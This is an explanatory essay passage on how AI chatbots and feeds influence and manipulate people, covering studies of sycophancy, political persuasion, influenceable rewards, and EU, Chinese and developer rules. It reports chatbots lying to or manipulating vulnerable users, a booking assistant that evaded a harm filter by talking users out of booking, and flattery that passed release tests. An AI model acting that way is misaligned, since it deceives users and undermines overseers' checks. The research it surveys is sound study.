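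The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The trend therefore does not prove that training had made the models more manipulative.

### What developers have changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, even when users in a trial like it. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would give more weight to problems found by staff who try out a model, and would have volunteers test some models before release. These are sensible changes, though outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps to them. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up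 ratings as a reward, which it still considered a useful signal.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a broader reward removes the incentive. Companies often train a preference model to predict how good people would find an answer, then use its score as the reward. The researchers took a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, such as requests for a moral verdict, and had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each. They picked the answer that the preference model scored highest. If the model scored risky answers higher, the selected answer should have been risky more often when there were more answers to choose from.

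The share of risky answers hardly changed, which is fairly good news because users' ratings alone would seem to favour such answers. But the preference model did not discourage them either, so training with it would probably leave the problem unchanged. The researchers have published their instructions for rating conversations, which other companies could use to check their own chatbots.

Williams and Carroll tried to remove the harmful behaviour during training. They added examples of safe conduct, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but this had little success. They also had another language model remove conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but it backfired with the booking assistant, which stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking at all. The other model was less likely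 to flag this as harmful.

Standard tests did little to reveal the problem. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same on tests for sycophancy and toxic language as they had before training, and the added safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference. OpenAI's new tests might well catch another update that flatters everybody, but to catch a chatbot that behaves badly with one user in 50, the company would need some idea of who those users are and then test the chatbot with users like them.

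## What can it do to public opinion and politics?

Influence on public opinion can do harm without leaving any one user worse off, whereas a user who is talked into a bad purchase bears the cost and may eventually notice it. Someone who becomes slightly keener on a tax cut after talking to a chatbot has lost nothing and may have learned something. But if the chatbot moves millions of people in the same direction, it can change the result of a close vote, which also affects people who never used it.

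This influence gives power to whoever controls the system. A newspaper owner has similar power, but anyone can buy the paper and see which way it leans. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can't easily check whether the answers favour one side.

AI can also make people doubt whether they are talking to a person. If a campaign uses one program to run ten accounts on a political forum, a reader may mistake the campaign's opinion for a popular one. Once she knows this happens, she may start to distrust the real people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

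### How small shifts add up

Suppose an election has a million voters, and 5% of them talk to a chatbot that promotes one of the two candidates. If the conversations raise her support among those 50,000 people by two percentage points, she gains 1,000 voters, or 0.1 points of the total. If all 1,000 would otherwise have voted for her rival, her lead grows by 0.2 points. Only a few elections are close enough for that to change the result.

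The total effect is the share of voters reached multiplied by the average shift among them. A slight bias in a popular chatbot can therefore matter as much as a persuasive campaign that reaches few people. For example, a company whose chatbot reaches half of all voters could produce the same 0.1-point effect by shifting their support by only 0.2 points.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how much a single conversation can change people's opinions on policy. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

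The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Some were ordinary online workers, and others were the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
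|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

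The gap between the AI and the coached debaters did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the researchers think the volume of information explains most of its usual advantage. That is plausible, but the limits changed both length and delay, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The website also stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign's staff could do both, so they might come closer to the AI than the debaters did.

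In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21p.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers again asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A conversation in spring would therefore give a campaign at most a small benefit by autumn.

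### What persuades people, and the cost in accuracy

An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

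Information about the individual added much less, about 0.4 points on average. This counts against the common fear that AI will sway voters mainly by tailoring its arguments to each of them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked better. The models in the larger study were also given little more than a person's age, politics and stated reasons, far less than people tell a chatbot when they confide in it.

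Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a scoring model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without access to the largest models could therefore build a persuasive one, and big companies' safeguards on their own products wouldn't stop it.

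The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Over the whole study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

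The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model that was told to make up information became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of supporting facts may run out of good ones.

In the experiments with debaters, a partner's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied or made things up. A system that learns only from changes in opinion would therefore be penalized very little for getting facts wrong.

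### Candidates and petitions

People may hold their view of a presidential candidate more firmly than their view of a policy they seldom think about. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in which a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*).

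That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The shift is still small, since a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on such a scale will almost certainly vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made some of them more wary.

A campaign can also win by getting its supporters to act, without changing anyone's mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. A conversation with a chatbot that argued for the petition raised the share who signed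 by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Factual arguments were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. The debater experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot could affect turnout. The petition results may be a poor guide too, because signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than going to a polling station.

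### Changing what people see

A social media feed can influence opinion by determining whose arguments people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of American users of X, without the company's help, in the summer before the presidential election. A language model identified posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

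In total, 1,256 people completed the study. After a week of altered feeds, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The uncertainty range for each result only narrowly excludes zero. The researchers equate these effects with roughly three years of change in American polarisation, but they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the change may not have lasted. Across all groups, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting what they saw.

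That experiment shows what a feed could do if somebody changed it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the feed X was already using. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch, and 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33%. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not change.

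Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This might also explain why an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect, since it only switched the algorithm off. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default, and the researchers could not rule out that this explains part of the result.

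The algorithm showed more conservative posts and less than half as many posts from news organisations. It is unclear whether anyone intended this. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. A feed designed to increase engagement could unintentionally favour one side if that side's posts got more clicks.

### Would anybody listen?

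About three quarters of the people in Gauthier's study already used X's algorithmic feed when they enrolled, whereas a campaign with a persuasive chatbot has to find an audience. Participants in the debater experiments earned about £12 an hour, but a voter who gets an unwanted political text can delete it. Ben Tappin, who worked on all three of the Hackenburg studies, argues that in digital mass persuasion, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness and can matter more. A less persuasive message may well achieve more if it reaches many more people.

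AI makes conversations with voters much cheaper. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that an AI doesn't tire and often costs less than a person, and the canvassers in the experiments earned £140 an hour. But lower costs don't give voters more time or make them more interested in politics.

Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. If both candidates in the earlier example reach 5% of voters with equally good chatbots, neither gains anything. If one reaches 5% and the other 3%, the first gains 0.04 points instead of 0.1. This is somewhat reassuring when both sides can buy the same technology, but its supplier could still favour one side by refusing to let its model argue for certain positions.

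People may also resist a chatbot that they think is taking sides, though this doesn't protect those who don't suspect a bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics. ChatGPT was less convincing when people thought it was politically biased.

The best reply to the sceptics is that many people already talk to chatbots without being paid. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and cite evidence that this can shift their views. Participants in the 2025 study could have left with their full fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average.

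This removes only part of the exposure problem. Somebody who asks how to register to vote hasn't asked for an argument about immigration, and an ordinary chatbot has no instruction to start one. The large effects came from models that researchers had told to persuade people. But a biased chatbot with many regular users would not need such large effects to shift public opinion. It could also influence users again before the effect of the last conversation had worn off, although whether the effects of repeated conversations add up is an open question.

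### What is known about real votes

None of these experiments could observe how people voted. For their main result, Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference on a scale, and the algorithm on X changed people's views on issues but not their party loyalties. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook during the 2020 American election. Those people reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The experiment also tested the effect of Facebook as a whole, not just the algorithm that ranks its posts.

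A chatbot's effect on real votes could be large enough to matter and still be very hard to detect. A simple experiment would need about 10,000 voters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in a close race. If only 5% of one group talked to the chatbot, and the researchers didn't know which voters had, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.1 points, and the experiment would need about four million voters in each group.

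## Where does helpful influence end and manipulation begin?

A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate might win her as many votes as one that quietly favours her, but many people would call only the quiet one manipulative. The size of an effect is therefore not enough to identify manipulation. Nor is the training method, since Dezfouli and colleagues used the same one to train a fair trustee and one that exploited its investors. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several other tests, but each gives doubtful results in some fairly ordinary cases.

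### Hidden influence that exploits a weakness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The chatbots in Williams and Carroll's simulations fit this definition because they singled out gullible users for harmful advice, and a real user in that position would have no way of knowing that other people were getting better answers. The bots in Shirado and Christakis's colouring puzzle don't fit it. Players didn't know about them, but the bots only picked unexpected colours and exploited nobody's weakness.

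A companion app that begs its user not to leave is harder to classify. It exploits guilt, but the user can see what it is doing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* classifies influence that a person notices as persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. But it also defines coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and the user can always close the app. If she notices the plea, resents it and stays anyway, she has been neither persuaded nor coerced under these definitions.

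If we call the plea covert because the user doesn't know why the company included it, then almost all AI systems would influence people covertly, since few people understand how any of them works. Surveys can't easily settle the question, because asking people whether a system changed them will lead some to agree that it did.

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, the ability to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous. For example, a shopper may still run her life by her own goals even if a chatbot tricks her into buying the wrong fitness tracker. If the objection is right, researchers have to measure whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does.

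### Incentive, intent and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats covertness as one of four features that a definition might use. The others are incentive, intent and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises its reward. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes. For example, a recommended video changes a user's interests, her interests affect what she clicks next week, and those clicks count towards the system's reward. Because a path from the system's action to its reward runs through the user's interests, the system has an incentive to change them. Designers can look for such paths before they release a system.

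An incentive to change people is often harmless. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe about maths, and it would be useless without one. A system can also manipulate people without such an incentive. A language model might copy a guilt trip from a novel, even though training on the novel rewarded it only for imitating the text.

Intent helps distinguish manipulation from misleading someone by accident. During training, a program sometimes tries actions at random, and it would be odd to call it manipulative because one of them happened to mislead someone. One definition counts an action as intended if the program performed it, could have done something else, and estimated that no alternative would score higher. This definition is hard to apply to a language model, which has no readable list of such estimates.

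Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system finds a new way to keep its influence. Williams and Carroll's booking assistant did something similar when it stopped lying to users and began talking them out of booking instead. The change came from retraining, so although it looks purposeful, it doesn't prove that the assistant planned anything.

People can also manipulate without meaning to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites the view that manipulators need only aim for a result and be reckless about how they get it. That standard seems better suited to companies, which can train a system on clicks without wanting it to mislead anyone.

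The paper also discusses a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Sabour and colleagues' shopping chatbot would do harm in this sense if a buyer followed its advice and bought a product that never arrived. But if someone lied to get a friend onto a better flight, the lie would still seem manipulative. Defaults on organ donor forms raise a similar problem. Changing the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change it back. Many would call the result good, but one could still object that the change takes advantage of inertia.

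### Bypassing reason

A common alternative is to ask whether the influence bypasses a person's reasoning. This gives a clear answer for an image that flashes past too quickly to see, since nobody can weigh a message they haven't noticed. It also explains what is wrong with the companion app's plea, which gives the user no good reason to stay.

Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are a counterexample. They may tell a smoker nothing new and work mainly by frightening her, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. The fear they cause matches the danger, which is a relevant difference from a companion app's pretended distress.

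True statements can also mislead. Somebody who doesn't want you to board a plane could tell you about several recent crashes. You might reason carefully about each story and still overestimate the risk, because you didn't hear about the safe landings. The steering program in the choice game also worked this way, since players reasoned sensibly about results that the program had arranged.

This is a serious gap for any test of chatbots, which seem to persuade people mainly with facts. An auditor who checks only whether a chatbot appeals to reason, or whether each of its claims is true, will miss a chatbot that leaves out all the facts and arguments for the other side.

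### Would the person approve?

The reminders in the REINFORCE trial seem acceptable largely because the patients had agreed to receive them. A general test could be whether people approve of an influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and adjust its recommendations accordingly. Meta could later ask them whether they approve of how they have changed.

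This has the advantage of letting users decide what counts as harm. It would also permit showing the frightening pictures to a smoker who wants help to quit. But a platform that earns money from people's time has a reason not to ask, or to ignore the answers. Some requests would also be wrong to grant, such as a man's request that a chatbot keep him angry enough to attack his neighbour.

A deeper problem is that the influence itself may have caused the user's approval. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A user may be sincerely grateful to a chatbot that convinced her of a government plot.

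### When influence changes the values that judge it

Suppose an AI system can either leave a woman alone or steer her into a different way of life. By her present values, she rates being left alone 5 and the new life 2. Steering her would also change her values, and she would then rate the new life 8 and being left alone 3.

| Whose values give the score | Left alone | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at present | 5 | 2 |
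| Hers after steering | 3 | 8 |

Steering makes her life three points worse by her present values and five points better by her later ones. A system that optimizes for her satisfaction at the end would steer her, because she would then score her life 8, rather than the 5 she would give it if the system left her and her values alone. The score would be higher partly because the system had changed the values she uses to judge her life.

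The scores aren't enough to determine which answer is right. The woman might be a smoker who wants to be left alone now but would be glad to have quit, or a sensible person whom the system could draw into a conspiracy theory that she would then enjoy. The scores could be the same in both cases, but most people would want the system to act differently.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards from a scoring rule that never changes:

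total = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges an outcome:

total = Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The system's actions can change a person's values (θ), so the designers have to decide which version of those values to use for scoring. They could use the values at the start (θ₀), at each moment (θₜ) or at the end (θ_H). Carroll and colleagues argue that designers already make this choice when they use common training methods, usually without thinking about it.

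Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning typically count each click when it happens, so they judge every step by the user's values at that moment. In the paper's main example, such a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later step at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the theories scores a total of zero after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

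Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of values and can't change back. If her average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change her. Enough later rewards will outweigh any initial loss.

The usual way of training chatbots, on people's ratings, is closer to using the values at the end, since people judge an answer after reading it. This gives the system even more freedom, because the person's earlier objections never count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and hiding information can be understood as ways of getting a person to approve of an answer by the time she rates it. Their comparison with real training methods relies on simplifications, but it fits the problems that Williams and Carroll later found in simulations.

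A system that stuck to the person's original values would have protected Bob, but only because he started using it before he became a conspiracy theorist. If he had already been one, it would have kept him that way, and even tried to convert him back if he later changed his mind. Asking him regularly for his values wouldn't necessarily help, since he would keep asking for conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot that stuck to a patient's original values could reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking because the patient approved of them when treatment began.

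Serving a person's original values can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition would encourage him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

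### Why not forbid all influence?

If nobody can say whose values should count, a cautious designer might decide that the system must leave people's values alone. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if her values develop differently from how they would have developed had it done nothing. They consider a system that tries to satisfy her at each moment but is not allowed to influence her. In most of their examples, this restriction prevents the system from taking any action.

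That rule would forbid the maths tutor from teaching even a pupil who asked to learn, and a therapy chatbot from helping a patient think differently. It would also require designers to decide what "doing nothing" means. A social media company might compare its feed with a chronological one, a competitor's, or no social media at all, and each comparison could give a different answer. Gauthier and colleagues' study suggests that even a chronological feed isn't neutral, because it shows posts from accounts that the algorithm led people to follow. A person's values can also change for the worse without any AI system, and the rule would then prevent the system from helping.

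Another idea is to make the system short-sighted, so that it can't gain from changing people slowly. This removes some harmful influence but encourages other kinds. A system that optimizes only for the next click has no incentive to accept Bob's initial displeasure, but it does have an incentive to show him clickbait, which gets a click now and makes him trust its recommendations less later. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

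Carroll and colleagues also propose a more permissive rule. The system may influence a person if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values she might come to hold. Influencing the woman in the first example fails this test, because under her present values the new life scores 2 and being left alone scores 5. If the new life scored 6 under those values, the system could steer her, since it would then be the better outcome under both her present and later values.

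This is the most attractive of their proposals, because it allows a good tutor and forbids converting Bob. But it rules out anything that is objectionable under even one set of values a person could acquire, including some very strange ones. In many settings the system could again end up doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should then ask whether to build it at all.

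Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose values count, and find that each one either encourages harmful influence or forbids too much. Their examples are simple and invented, with values and their changes known in advance, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose tastes change, even without a theory of whose values should count.

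A practical compromise would be to ask people both before and after the system influences them. If a patient chose to receive reminders and is still glad of them six months later, her two answers together are much better evidence than either alone. The reminders can't have produced her first answer, and the second reflects experience she didn't have at the start.

The two answers will sometimes conflict. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then changes her mind and asks it to order fast food. A designer has to decide whether her earlier plan or her present choice matters more. The designer might, for example, let her cancel the plan only after a day's delay.

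### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers have had to draw a line without solving these problems. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems, and the prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025). Its main rule on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies when four conditions hold together:

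- A company or other organisation sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

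The ban thus requires both bypassed reasoning and harm, but the influence doesn't always have to be hidden. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* count some techniques that people notice but can't resist as manipulative, which could include a guilt trip.

An AI system can manipulate people without anyone intending it to. The Commission, citing *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, says a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data. It adds that a system can also learn them by gaming human feedback. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that is designed to promote healthy habits but pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack. The maker would break the law if it had not taken suitable precautions, even though it did not intend the harm.

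Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the system must also distort behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. The article does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include grief or loneliness, so a chatbot that exploited a recent widower might fall outside it unless his age or finances also made him vulnerable. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply, because the Commission counts messages that exploit other individual weaknesses as a possible manipulative technique.

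The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A companion app that delays a user's goodbye by a minute and a half would probably not meet it, unless repeated use made people seriously dependent. The Commission gives the example of a companion that fosters addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicide. But according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines treat companions that merely aim to be more engaging, without manipulation or deception, as unlikely to cause significant harm. They treat subliminal help to quit smoking the same way, so a system could secretly influence someone without her consent because the influence seems good for her.

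The ban also seems badly suited to political influence that shifts each voter only slightly, because the Commission excludes "minor influence" on behaviour. The Commission recognises that harm to individuals can add up to harm to society, but it is doubtful that a slight bias spread across many people could meet all four conditions.

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o would be a hard case. The company did not set out to manipulate anybody, but the Commission's guidelines cover manipulation that a system learns from feedback. They exempt incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A regulator would have to decide whether OpenAI's tests before the launch were good enough, and would need evidence that the flattery was likely to cause significant harm.

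Regulators will normally consider how a system would affect an average member of the group it targets. This test could miss a chatbot that behaves badly with one user in 50, but the guidelines allow regulators to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised.

The Act exempts researchers' work building and studying manipulative systems before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. That limit matters for systems that improve by experimenting on the public.

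The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Countries had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that enforce the Act, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The Commission wrote its guidelines before that deadline, so their examples are hypothetical. It is unclear whether any authority has since penalised a company for manipulation under these articles. The law firm Wiggin notes that the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

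### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, are narrower but more specific. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must not use emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. They must not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships.

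These prohibitions match what researchers have found in chatbots much more closely than the European ban does. A ban on excessive catering is close to a ban on sycophancy, and the aim of protecting real relationships fits the finding that sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a quarrel. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not hold her back by continuing the conversation. This seems to forbid all the replies companion apps used to try to delay a goodbye.

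Providers must also remind users after every two hours of continuous use if the users show signs of dependence. They may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. Before launching a service, a provider must assess its safety and report to the authorities, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

But the rules exclude customer service, work assistants, educational services and chatbots that answer factual questions, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A shopping assistant with a hidden aim or a chatbot that calmly misinforms people about a policy could therefore fall outside the rules, though other Chinese laws may apply. The boundary is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which might help someone with a spreadsheet and later discuss her divorce.

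In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese journal article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the unclear definitions and the use of a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They would take mental state into account. That makes sense, since a depressed 35-year-old could need more protection than a healthy pensioner. But it would also require providers to collect or infer very sensitive information, which a less scrupulous company could use to find easy targets.

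The fines are too small to matter much to a large company. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and reach at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and does harm. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would matter more. App stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment before they list it. After less than three months, it is too early to judge how strictly the authorities will apply these rules, and it is unclear whether they have punished anyone yet.

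### Developers' own thresholds

Developers can also set their own limits, which can apply before a product reaches the public. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models. It created a "critical capability level", a threshold for abilities dangerous enough to require extra precautions. The threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

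This threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas the European ban depends on what a system does and the harm likely to follow. A company could therefore act before anyone is harmed. But measuring a model's ability to manipulate requires experiments on people, and the results depend on the task and on how hard the model tries.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes such an experiment, which randomly assigned people to a model with explicit steering, one with non-explicit steering or a comparison group without AI. The researchers measured people's attitudes and behaviour, and assessed efficacy (how well manipulation works) separately from propensity (how readily the model attempts it). A company needs to know both, because a model that often tries to manipulate people but fails needs different safeguards from one that seldom tries but usually succeeds. In March 2026 Google DeepMind still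 called its threshold "exploratory".

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes harmful manipulation as a form of misuse. That category fits fraud or a propaganda campaign, but it fits GPT-4o's flattery poorly because nobody was misusing the model. A threshold for substantial changes in high-stakes situations would also miss small effects on many people, such as a companion app getting each user to stay slightly longer every day.

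No regulator enforces this threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, praises several improvements but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's flattering update shows how a company's own rules can fail. The rules discouraged sycophancy, but the release tests didn't check for it. Google DeepMind does test for manipulation, but it still largely decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold and what to do about it.

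## How have people reacted when hidden influence came to light?

Google DeepMind can choose how to test its models for manipulation, but it can't choose how people will react if they learn that a model has influenced them. People usually learn of hidden influence late, from a journalist, a scientific paper or somebody who is selling the technique. Four disclosures became especially well known:

| Case | What happened | How people found out | Effect |
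|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advertising, 1957 | A market researcher claimed to have flashed slogans at cinema audiences | He announced it himself | Nobody could reproduce it |
| Facebook, 2014 | Facebook hid some emotional posts from users | A journal published the experiment | Real but tiny |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | A consultancy obtained Facebook users' data to profile voters | A former employee spoke to journalists | Unknown |
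| Reddit, 2025 | Researchers posted AI-written comments under invented identities | The forum's moderators told its members | Possibly large, but the evidence is weak |

### Subliminal advertising

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told reporters that he had found a way to advertise to people without their noticing. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* recounts his claim that, during showings of the film *Picnic* in New Jersey, a projector had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds, too briefly for anyone to read. Over six weeks, popcorn sales supposedly rose by 58% and soda sales by 18%.

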